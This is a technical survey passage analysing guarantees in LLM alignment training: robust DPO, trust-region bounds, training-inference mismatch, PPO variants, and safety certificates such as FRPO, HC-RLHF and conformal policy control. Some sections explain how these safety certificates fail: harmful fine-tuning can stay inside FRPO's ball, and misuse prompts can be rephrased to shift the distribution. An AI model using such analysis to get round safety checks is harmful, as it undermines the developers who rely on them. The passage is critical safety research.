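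*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, AAMAS short paper, 2026) lets the true reward of each response $y$ differ from its estimate by at most $\kappa(y)$, a bound set separately for each response. Training for the worst case subtracts $\kappa(y)$ from each estimated reward, so the robust policy is the DPO policy with each response reweighted by $e^{-\kappa(y)/\beta}$. This helps when one response has a slightly higher estimated reward than another but its estimate is much less certain, a problem described in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026).

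The intervals come from the graph of comparisons for a prompt, in which responses are points and each comparison is a link. Responses with few links get wider intervals. The proof that the intervals contain the true rewards, with probability at least $1-\delta$, assumes the following:

- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The comparisons for each prompt connect all its possible responses, directly or through others.
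- Rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$ and add up to zero for each prompt.
- The estimate is the one that makes the observed labels most probable.

The width also contains a constant that the paper doesn't specify.

The second assumption rules out ordinary preference data. Most prompts come with a single pair of responses, and the theorem doesn't cover the enormous number of others a language model could give. For the two responses in the pair, the graph is symmetric, so both intervals have the same width. Subtracting the same number from both scores leaves their difference unchanged, so the robust policy prefers one to the other exactly as much as plain DPO does.

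With three responses the method has an effect, but the numbers are extreme. Suppose labellers compared A with B 100 times and B with C once. For $B=1$, 95% confidence and an unspecified constant of 1, the half-widths are about 7.9 for A, 7.8 for B and 15.6 for C. All rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the intervals are certain to contain the true rewards but give no information about them. At $\beta=1$, using these intervals still makes C about 2,000 times less likely relative to A and B, even if the labeller preferred C in its only comparison.

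Ahmed and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with risky and safe actions, where it earned a return of 0.609 against 0.570 for DPO and violated the constraints 73% less often. In their language-model test, they reweighted a DPO model's outputs by an ambiguity score based on the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. They did not use the intervals from the theorem. Accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 58%, with a confidence interval from 48% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The average log-probability gap grew from 22.0 to 23.1. A larger gap means more confidence in the preferred response, and pessimism about uncertain rewards should usually produce less confidence, but Ahmed and colleagues count the increase as a success.

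## Guarantees that limit how far the model moves in training

Reinforcement learning changes a policy through hundreds of small updates, and a trust-region guarantee covers one update at a time. Under this guarantee, if the new policy stays close to the one that generated the training responses, the gain predicted from those responses is close to the real gain. Gain is measured by the reward used for training, so the guarantee does not protect against a flawed reward model.

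### Why the error grows with the square of the length

Let $\mu$ be the sampling policy, which wrote the responses, and $\pi$ the updated policy. For token $t$ of a response, $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\mu$, given everything before it. The exact change in average reward is

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\Big(\prod_{t=1}^T\rho_t-1\Big)\Big].$$

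For long responses, this product varies so widely that no realistic sample gives a good estimate of the average. Training therefore maximizes a surrogate that replaces the product with a sum:

$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^T(\rho_t-1)\Big].$$

For two tokens with a ratio of 1.1 each, the product gives a change of 0.21 and the sum gives 0.20. For 100 such tokens, the product gives about 13,780 and the sum gives 10. The difference between the two is exactly

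$$\sum_{t=1}^T(\rho_t-1)\Big(\prod_{j>t}\rho_j-1\Big).$$

Suppose that after every possible prefix, the next-token distributions of the two policies are within $\varepsilon$ of each other in total variation. The first factor has average size at most $2\varepsilon$, and the second has average size at most $2(T-t)\varepsilon$ because the shifts at later tokens add up. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total error is at most $4\varepsilon^2\sum_t(T-t)=2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2$. This bound is quadratic in $T$ because it sums over pairs of tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, $\varepsilon\le\sqrt{\delta/2}$, the error is at most $T(T-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any single token.

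Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula to calculate an error bound of about 1,677 for 4,096 tokens and $\delta=10^{-4}$, although the average reward can't change by more than 1. At the same $\delta$, the bound is already 0.99 for a response of 100 tokens. For the bound to fall to 1 at 4,096 tokens, $\delta$ would have to be about $6\times10^{-8}$.

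### Trust Region Masking

Li, Liu and colleagues tighten the bound in two ways. First, they apply Pinsker's inequality to whole prefixes, which shows that the shift grows with the square root of the number of tokens and gives a bound of $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\delta$. Second, they bound the shift by $D$, the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over complete responses, which gives $4T\varepsilon D$. The table shows the bounds' values for 4,096 tokens.

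| Assumptions | Growth with length | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Token KL at most $10^{-4}$, classical bound | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| The same, with the square-root argument | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Also a whole-response KL of 0.01 | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Also $\varepsilon=0.005$ and $D=0.05$ | $T$ | 4.1 |

The paper describes the result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of steady improvement for long responses. A bound of 4.1 is 409 times tighter than 1,677, but it is still vacuous for a reward between 0 and 1. The last row assumes that the distributions over complete responses differ by only 0.05, and that assumption alone limits the difference in average reward to 0.05. Certifying an improvement would require the surrogate to predict a gain above 4.1. Since the true gain is at most 0.05, the surrogate would have to overstate it by more than 4.

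If only the token-level limit is known, the error bound reaches 1 at $\delta \approx 3\times10^{-6}$. Certifying a 0.001 increase in average reward, which a single update might produce, would require a $\delta$ near $3\times10^{-9}$.

The training method, Trust Region Masking, discards every sampled response in which the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. The main experiment sets this threshold at 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the table. With that threshold, the tightest bound for a 4,096-token response is about 2,600. Even if the KL divergence over the whole response were as low as 0.01, the bound would be 183.

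The theorem also requires the divergence to stay below the threshold after every prefix that the sampling policy could reach, including prefixes that appear in no sampled response. Li, Liu and colleagues note in a remark that masking doesn't ensure this. If the condition holds, the mask removes nothing. If it fails, the error bound is invalid whatever the mask removes, because discarding a response changes the loss but not either policy. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore give masking two roles, testing the condition and keeping erratic gradients out of training.

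Masking can disprove the precondition more easily than it can confirm it. A single rejected response proves the precondition false, so the recommended check, that the method accepts more than 70% of responses, can pass even when the precondition fails. Accepting every response is only weak evidence that the precondition holds, because a batch of 512 responses has a 60% chance of missing a violation that occurs in one response in 1,000.

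They also prove a version without the precondition, which subtracts the rejection rate, the distance $D$ and an error term for the accepted responses from the gain the surrogate predicts. If 30% of responses are rejected, the predicted gain has to exceed 0.3 even before the other two terms are subtracted. The other two terms weaken the guarantee more, since the error term contains a factor of up to $e^{41}$ at 4,096 tokens even if every accepted token's ratio is within about 1% of 1.

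In practice, masking kept training stable on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while PPO's clipping made training less stable. A looser limit of 0.1 on the largest divergence failed alone, and so did a limit of 0.002 on the average, but the two together worked. However, long responses have more chances to break a limit on the largest divergence. If each token breaks it with a probability of one in 10,000, the mask keeps 95% of 500-token responses but only 20% of 16,000-token ones, so the model trains on fewer long chains of reasoning.

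### Two programs with the same weights

On the first update after sampling, $\pi$ and $\mu$ should be the same policy, so the surrogate should have no error. They usually differ because a fast inference program generates the responses, while a separate training program recomputes their probabilities and computes the gradients. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces the disagreement to differences in numerical precision, the code for each operation, the order of additions and where the programs round. The order of additions matters because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms.

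*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the inference program's top choice was "that", while the training program gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap between the two programs' log-probabilities was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token. Li, Liu and colleagues report that the token's probability can then drop from 0.9 to 0.001.

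To measure the damage, the Qwen3-8B paper introduces VeXact, an inference program whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. It reports two training runs of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that differed only in the inference program. Both used REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. The training reward reached 0.753 with VeXact, but with the ordinary inference program it peaked at 0.574 and fell to 0.255. This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a run.

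Standard monitoring can miss the problem. In many systems, the training program recomputes the old policy's probabilities and measures the KL divergence between its own old and new versions of the policy. This measurement leaves out the policy that generated the responses. In a GRPO run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps while the KL estimates stayed close to those of the healthy run.

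Using the inference program's own probabilities for the old policy doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the gradient still improves the policy that the training program computes. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of the tokens' log-probabilities moved opposite to the direction set by the reward, whereas none did with VeXact. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls the remaining problem a deployment gap, because the weights that are best in the training program may not be best in the program that serves users.

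Samples also go stale. To save time, many systems keep sampling from old weights while training continues. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes by evaluating the old weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ in the training program. With $p$ for the training program's probabilities and $q$ for the sampler's,

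$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}}_{\text{stale weights}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical difference}} .$$

The numerical part stayed roughly constant during training. The stale part grew, because each biased update enlarged the gap that biased the next one.

They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. Proper on-policy training reached 46.5% accuracy. The best correction also reached 46.5% with an 8-bit sampler, but only 32.0% with a sampler that kept its initial weights throughout. PPO reached 26.2% with the first sampler and 0% with the second. They also report collapses that didn't show up in the KL divergence measured on the sampler's prefixes. That measurement covers only contexts that the old policy produces, and a collapsed policy may produce quite different ones.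 The usual correction, which weights each token by its probability ratio, has the same limitation. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it corrects the next-token distribution but leaves the distribution of prefixes unchanged.

### What PPO's clipping controls

PPO and GRPO use clipping to discourage large updates. If the ratio $\rho_t$ is outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, and the update would push it further out, that token contributes no gradient. Even if every ratio stayed in this range, the total variation at a token could reach 0.1, and the classical bound at 4,096 tokens would be about 335,000.

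The probability ratio of one sampled token is also a poor measure of how far a distribution has moved. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, so PPO doesn't clip it, although the KL divergence is at least 0.18. A rare token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it, although hardly any probability has moved. Clipping a token also doesn't stop its probability from changing, because gradients from other tokens change the same weights.

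Clipping is also one-sided. If a response scored below average and a token's ratio is far above the range, clipping leaves the full gradient in place because that gradient pushes the ratio back down. When the high ratio comes from a numerical mismatch, the resulting update is huge and mistaken. Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.9 in the inference program and 0.001 in the training program, and they put the ratio at about 900. By their own definition, it is about 0.001. A ratio of 900 requires the reverse, with a probability of 0.001 in the inference program and 0.9 in the training program. This should affect fewer sampled tokens, because the inference program rarely samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.001.

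### Limits on average and cumulative divergence

In DPPO, Qi and colleagues replace the ratio with an estimate of the total variation at each token. Once this estimate exceeds a threshold, DPPO blocks updates that would move the token's ratio further from 1. The version that needs the least computation compares only the sampled token's probabilities under the old and new models. The difference between them is a lower bound on the total variation, and it can be zero even when the rest of the distribution has changed completely.

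They prove the classical bound and a second one based on average divergence, where "average" means the total over a response's tokens, averaged over responses. Call this total $S$. For rewards of size at most 1, the second bound is

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge L(\pi)-4S .$$

This bound can never certify an improvement. The average of $|\rho_t-1|$ is twice the total variation at that token, so $L(\pi)$ is at most $2S$, and the right-hand side is at most $-2S$. The bound limits how much worse an update can make the policy, but that limit is vacuous for long responses unless the divergence per token is tiny.

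Experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that such methods work by removing a few extreme updates, which is a simpler explanation and a far weaker requirement than the theorem's. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Training collapsed without any limit, but it was stable when they blocked only the updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a bad response. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 failed, and so did a threshold of 0.5 measured from the recomputed probabilities. A total variation of 0.5 would put the classical bound in the millions.

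Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add two rules to DPPO. Their method, CPPO, sets stricter limits for early tokens, which influence more of the response. It also keeps a running weighted average of the divergence and tightens the limit when the earlier tokens have used up their allowance. For rewards between −1 and 1, the error bound becomes

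$$2T(T-1)\,\frac{\delta\,\delta_b}{w_{\min}},$$

where $\delta$ now limits the total variation at a token, $\delta_b$ limits the running average, and $w_{\min}$ sets how far the limits loosen towards the end. With the values for their 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model (0.15, 0.015 and 0.8) and 8,000 tokens, this is about 360,000. A uniform limit of 0.15 gives 2.9 million, so the bound is eight times tighter and still useless. It also requires the limits to hold on every response, and the mask doesn't enforce that, for the reason Li, Liu and colleagues gave about their own.

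The table shows Mao and colleagues' results for three Qwen3 models, as percentages of correct answers on three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Method | Quantity it limits | 1.7B | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Ratio of each sampled token | 27.91 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| DPPO | Total variation at each token | 28.19 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| Masking, maximum | Largest KL in a response | 25.21 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
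| Masking, average | Average KL in a response | 26.87 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| CPPO | Total variation at each token and its running average | 31.88 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

CPPO beats DPPO by 2 to 6 points, and the comparison is fair because both use the same estimate of divergence and the same basic threshold. Masking by the largest divergence most closely matches the condition in the theorems, but it scores lowest on two of the three models. The bias against long responses may be part of the reason, since the 30-billion-parameter run allowed 16,000 tokens. Each figure is the best score reached during a run, which makes all the methods look better and can hide a later collapse.

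### Robustness to later fine-tuning

A developer may also want a model to stay safe after somebody else trains it further. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, build this into the first round of training. Their method, FRPO, maximizes the reward of the worst policy $Q$ that later training could reach, subject to the usual KL penalty towards the reference policy:

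$$\max_\pi\;\min_{Q:\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The radius $\rho$ limits the average divergence over prompts. The inner problem has the same exponential solution as it does for KL balls around training data, in which the worst $Q$ reweights each response by $e^{-r/\lambda}$. For a fixed $\lambda$, training maximizes $-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{-r/\lambda}]$. When $\lambda$ is large, this is roughly the average reward minus $1/(2\lambda)$ times the reward's variance, so a policy that is usually safe but occasionally terrible scores worse than a consistent one with the same average. The $\lambda$ that corresponds to the radius $\rho$ is about $s/\sqrt{2\rho}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward.

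In the clearest experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with either GRPO or FRPO, then fine-tuned it on code. Both versions scored 73.0% on a mathematics test before the fine-tuning on code. Afterwards, the GRPO model scored 42.3% and the FRPO model 64.5% with $\lambda=2$, while their coding scores were almost equal. FRPO scored higher than GRPO at all seven values of $\lambda$, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing the best one. In the safety experiments, FRPO's models also refused more harmful requests than GRPO's after ordinary fine-tuning on instructions or school mathematics.

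The guarantee is much weaker than these results because the theorem's radius is a KL divergence over whole responses, while Sabbaghi and colleagues measured divergence per token. They found values of 0.02 to 0.3 across their fine-tuning runs and used them as $\rho$ to choose $\lambda$. For a 300-token response, the corresponding whole-response divergence is 6 to 90. Their safety setting, $\lambda=0.2$ and $s\approx0.07$, implies a radius of only about 0.06, or 0.0002 per token, which is at least 100 times smaller than the divergence they measured.

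If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, no policy in a ball of radius 0.06 around it complies with more than about 6%, so the guarantee is informative. But a policy that always complies has a divergence of only 4.6 from this model, or 0.015 per token over 300 tokens, which is less than in any typical run in the experiments. A ball large enough to cover those runs therefore includes the policy that always complies, and the worst-case guarantee over it is vacuous.

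The theorem gives no guarantee outside the chosen ball. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that this matters little, because general helpfulness collapsed in their tests once the divergence passed about 0.3 per token, and nobody would want to use such a model. Their argument is plausible for the harmless datasets they used. But somebody who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples may not care about its general helpfulness, and the calculation above shows that they wouldn't need to leave the ball anyway.

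Compressing a model for deployment also changes its policy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, found that removing 20% of the channels in one type of layer reduced an agent's performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, to nearly zero. They extend the trust-region bound to policies with random changes of this kind, drawn from a distribution chosen in advance. They acknowledge that the distribution in deployment is generally unknown, and train with Gaussian noise instead. They define a policy as robust if most altered versions do nearly as well as the average altered version, regardless of how well the original does. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time before compression and 5% of the time after every kind of compression would therefore count as robust.

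## Safety certificates from held-out tests

The theorems so far use the way training works to predict how a policy will turn out. A developer can also test the trained policy on data that training never used. The calculation then doesn't depend on the size of the network, the length of the responses or the training method, because the test only measures one fixed policy.

### How HC-RLHF tests a candidate

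HC-RLHF, the high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues, is one of the Seldonian algorithms mentioned earlier. For a function $g$ that is positive when a model is unsafe, it has to satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(\mathrm{alg}(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{alg}(D)$ is whatever it returns when given the data $D$. In HC-RLHF, $g$ is the average score that a learned cost model $C$ gives to the policy's responses, minus a threshold $\tau$, which is usually zero.

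The method first splits the prompts into a training part and a test part. In one experiment, 72,000 prompts were for training and 4,000 for the test. Training maximizes the learned reward with a KL penalty, subject to a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

$$\text{mean cost}+K\cdot\text{standard deviation of cost}\;\le\;\tau .$$

The extra term is needed because training checks the cost thousands of times on the same prompts and tends to settle on a policy whose cost on those prompts is low partly by luck. $K$ combines twice the margin of the final test with four times the margin for a single training batch. For $\delta=0.1$, 4,000 test prompts and 128 responses per batch, $K$ is about 0.5, so training aims for a mean cost about half a standard deviation below the threshold.

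For the final test, the candidate writes a response to each of the $m$ test prompts, and the cost model scores them. From the mean $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores, the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound,

$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. With 4,000 prompts and $\delta=0.1$, the margin is only 0.02 standard deviations. If $U$ is at most $\tau$, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might keep the old model. (The published pseudocode compares $U$ with zero whatever $\tau$ is. With a threshold of −4 it would therefore certify only a mean cost below zero, unless the developer subtracts $\tau$ from the scores first.)

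If the algorithm returns an unsafe model, the true mean cost is above $\tau$ while $U$ is at or below it, so $U$ has underestimated the true mean. Training fixed the candidate before anyone used the test prompts, so the scores are independent draws whose expected value is the true mean cost, and $U$ underestimates that mean with probability at most $\delta$. This proof doesn't depend on how the developer trained the candidate, or on the pessimistic constraint, which only makes a pass more likely.

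The theorem limits the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe model, but not the share of returned models that are unsafe. Suppose a developer's training always ends with a mean cost just above the threshold. About one candidate in ten passes, and every model the developer releases is unsafe, which the theorem permits. If the developer trains ten such candidates and tests each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Reusing the same 4,000 prompts doesn't solve this, because a developer who adjusts training after a failed test has let the test data influence the next candidate.

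### A threshold that the labels don't determine

The test certifies that the mean cost is below zero, so the certificate is meaningful only if the cost model's zero point is. Chittepu and colleagues train this model with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, which doesn't determine the zero point of costs or rewards. Adding any function of the prompt, $h(x)$, to all the costs leaves the loss unchanged but shifts the mean cost by the average of $h$.

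Suppose two developers fit cost models to the same labels, and the models differ only in that the second model's costs are all 5 higher. A policy with a mean cost of −3 under the first model has a mean cost of 2 under the second. The first developer's test returns the policy and the second's returns "No Solution Found", although both models fit the labels equally well. In practice, this constant difference depends on the initial weights and the details of training, which have nothing to do with harm.

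The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. A recipe for poison may get a cost of −2 because the other responses to that prompt were even worse, while a slightly rude recipe for cake gets a cost of 1 because the alternatives were polite. Averaging these costs over prompts therefore combines numbers that have no common scale.

Safe RLHF, the 2023 method by Dai and colleagues that HC-RLHF builds on, addresses this problem by adding loss terms to its cost model that push costs up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones. One way is to add $-\log\sigma(C)$ for each response labelled harmful and $-\log\sigma(-C)$ for each labelled harmless. With these terms, shifting all the costs changes the loss. If a share $q$ of labellers would call a response harmful, these terms alone are smallest at $C=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so a cost of zero means that labellers are evenly divided. Chittepu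 and colleagues leave out the extra terms, which they describe as inflating the costs artificially, but keep the threshold of zero that those terms had made meaningful.

### What a low mean allows

Even with a well-defined zero, a policy with a low average cost can still give dangerous responses, because harmless responses with negative costs offset them. If harmless responses cost −12 and dangerous ones cost 12, a policy with a mean of −6 gives a dangerous response a quarter of the time. In the published comparisons, the cost model classed 1 to 3% of HC-RLHF's responses as harmful. The same test could certify the share of harmful responses if each response scored 1 when harmful and 0 otherwise, though the developer would still need a meaningful threshold between harmful and harmless.

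The t-test's normal approximation can also fail. Suppose ordinary responses have a cost of −0.01 and three in 10,000 have a cost of 40. The true mean is then 0.002, so the policy is unsafe. But a sample of 4,000 responses has a 30% chance of including none of the high-cost ones, in which case the policy passes. That is three times the error rate that $\delta=0.1$ allows. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem, but for costs between −20 and 20 its margin is 0.68, compared with 0.10 for the t-test when the standard deviation is 5.

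The certificate also requires prompts after release to have the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Suppose 5% of the test prompts are attempts at misuse with a mean cost of 20, and the rest have a mean cost of −3. The overall mean is −1.85, but it becomes positive once misuse exceeds about 13% of prompts.

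### The trials and an outside judge

Chittepu and colleagues checked the theorem by running HC-RLHF 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Each run used 1,000 data points resampled from a larger pool, with $\tau=0$ and $\delta=0.1$. No run returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just under the 10% that the theorem allows. But the runs shared a data pool and a cost model. Chittepu and colleagues also used that cost model to judge, on a large held-out dataset, whether each returned model was safe, so an error in the cost model would not show up as a failure.

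All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the results would have been the same without it. This is to be expected if training pushed the mean cost well below the threshold. Checking whether the test rejects unsafe models at the guaranteed rate would require running it on candidates whose true mean cost is slightly above the threshold and counting how many pass.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's models were safe at all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF's were safe only at the first three. The experiment had one run per threshold and again used the cost model to judge safety.

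GPT-4o mini, a small model in the GPT-4 family, compared pairs of responses. This was the only check that didn't use the cost model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Overall, on safety prompts | 27.7 | 55.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
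| Llama 3.2, 3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Overall, on safety prompts | 34.9 | 44.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

HC-RLHF leads in every row, but the evidence is stronger for helpfulness than for harmlessness, which is what the method certifies. The rows for those two criteria use 100 prompts each. If the two methods were equally harmless, gaps in harmlessness at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. If they were equally helpful, the observed gaps in helpfulness would occur less than 1% of the time. Both methods clearly beat the models before preference training. For example, the judge rated HC-RLHF's Llama responses more harmless than the earlier model's on 85 prompts and less harmless on 7. These comparisons suggest that the cost model measures something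 that a separate judge also rates as harm. They can't show that the threshold is in the right place, since the better of two responses may still be harmful.

### Conformal Policy Control

HC-RLHF either returns the whole candidate or rejects it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, look for the best compromise between an old policy known to be safe, $\pi_0$, and a newly trained one, $\pi_t$. Their method limits how much more likely each response can become:

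$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_t(y\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ caps the density ratio and is not a penalty strength. A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. The developer can use the compromise policy without retraining by sampling a draft from either policy and accepting it with a probability that depends on the density ratio.

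The safe policy's past responses, each with an observed loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and $B$, determine how large $\beta$ can be. For each value of $\beta$, the method weights response $i$ by $w_i=\pi^{(\beta)}/\pi_0$ and estimates the average loss as

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}} .$$

The terms with $w_{\max}$ account for the next, unseen response, which the method assumes has the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. The search starts from the smallest $\beta$, raises it step by step, and stops before the estimate first exceeds the user's risk tolerance $\alpha$. Trying every $\beta$ and keeping the largest one with an estimate within $\alpha$ would favour values whose risk the data happened to underestimate.

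Suppose the safe policy gives a cautious answer 90% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time, while the new policy does the reverse. If a fifth of the detailed answers are false and none of the cautious ones are, the safe policy's risk is 2% and the new policy's is 18%. With a tolerance of 10% and 1,000 typical responses from the safe policy, the search stops at $\beta\approx0.92$. The compromise policy gives detailed answers 48% of the time, so its true risk is 9.6%. It generates about five drafts for each answer it delivers.

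The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The safe policy's true risk is at most $\alpha$.
- The losses have a known upper limit $B$.
- Every response possible under one policy is possible under the others.
- The prompts keep the same distribution.
- The data are exchangeable after reweighting, meaning that their order carries no information once the weights have accounted for the change of policy.

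Under these assumptions, the average loss of the policy that the method selects is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in the selected $\beta$ when one calibration example replaces another. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $B=1$, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 gives a limit of 14.5%, and the limit is vacuous once $\epsilon$ reaches 1.

The theorem also requires exact weights. When the data come from several rounds of training, computing them requires summing over all possible orders of the data, which is infeasible. Prinster and colleagues replace the earlier policies with a single mixture and estimate $w_{\max}$ from samples, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their runs.

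For long responses, even a single round takes a lot of data. In the earlier example with 1,000 choices between synonyms, half of the new policy's responses are more than 150 times as likely as under the old one. Setting $\beta=150$ allows weights of up to about 243. With fewer than roughly 2,200 past responses, the terms for the unseen response then use up a tolerance of 10%, even if none of the past responses caused any loss. At a tolerance of 1%, the developer needs at least about 24,000.

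### Average risk and high-probability risk

HC-RLHF's theorem limits how often the method returns an unsafe model. Prinster and colleagues' theorem limits the average loss over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A method can meet a 10% limit on average loss even if it selects a perfect policy nine times out of ten and an always harmful one the tenth time. A developer who runs the method only once may care a great deal about the 10% chance of getting the harmful policy.

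Each kind of guarantee implies a weaker form of the other. If the average loss is at most 1%, Markov's inequality implies that the selected policy's risk exceeds 10% in at most a tenth of runs. Conversely, if the risk is at most 10% with probability 90%, and losses never exceed 1, the average loss is at most 19%. Neither kind covers a particular user. Prinster and colleagues say that their guarantee is suited to deciding whether to release a policy to a population, and is less informative about a single answer.

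The medical experiment shows the benefit of the weaker guarantee, though it tests a related method that filters claims and does not change the policy. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and the filter deleted claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can raise this share. If the most confident claim is false and two less confident ones are true, deleting the true ones raises the false share from a third to 100%. Earlier conformal methods assumed that stricter settings never increase the loss, but the new method does not.

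Across 25 random splits of the data, the filter kept the average share of false claims at or below every target. It also retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more. One alternative, Learn Then Test, must delete more claims to give its high-probability guarantee.

The policy method's only test on a language model is small. A Pythia model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules, and was trained with DPO on the results of each round. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose to over 80%. The method limited this share, and with tolerances above 60% it found slightly better sequences than uncontrolled training, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A program decides whether a sequence is feasible, so the certified loss is the real loss. But a tolerance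 of 60% is far more than a hospital could accept, and sequences of only 32 tokens avoid most of the problems with density ratios.

### Bounds computed on the training problems

Zhu and colleagues also certify a finished model, but they use the problems it was trained on. An ordinary test on those problems would be invalid because training used them to choose the model, so their bound covers every model that training might have chosen. For one fixed model and $m$ problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta')/(2m)}$, where $\delta'$ is the chance of error. To cover all the possible models at once, the proof gives each one a share of the total chance of error $\delta$. That share is $\delta'=\delta\,2^{-C}$, where $C$ is again the number of bits that describe the model's change. Substituting it into the margin produces the term $C\log2$ in their penalty.

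A language model can give different answers to the same problem, so the proof separates the randomness from the model. To choose the next token, one draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution for each possible token, adds it to that token's score, and then picks the token with the highest total. This gives every token exactly its usual probability. The answer is now a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model, and the random numbers don't depend on the model, as the standard argument requires.

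It is harder to make the description short without losing accuracy. Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher with reinforcement learning and an ordinary adapter of unlimited size. They then train a student on the teacher's token probabilities for the student's own answers, changing only a few parameters in each layer, and round each of those parameters to one of five values. The student keeps 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its change from the base model is on average about 14,800 times smaller. Training such a tiny adapter directly with reinforcement learning gave bounds 15% lower on average.

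They did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. The bounds were 6 to 11% below the student's accuracy and 9 to 51% above the base model's. These bounds apply only to the student, so a company that releases the more accurate teacher gets no guarantee. In every domain except database queries, replacing the teacher with the student lowered accuracy by 6 to 11%, roughly as much as the statistical penalty of 7 to 8%.

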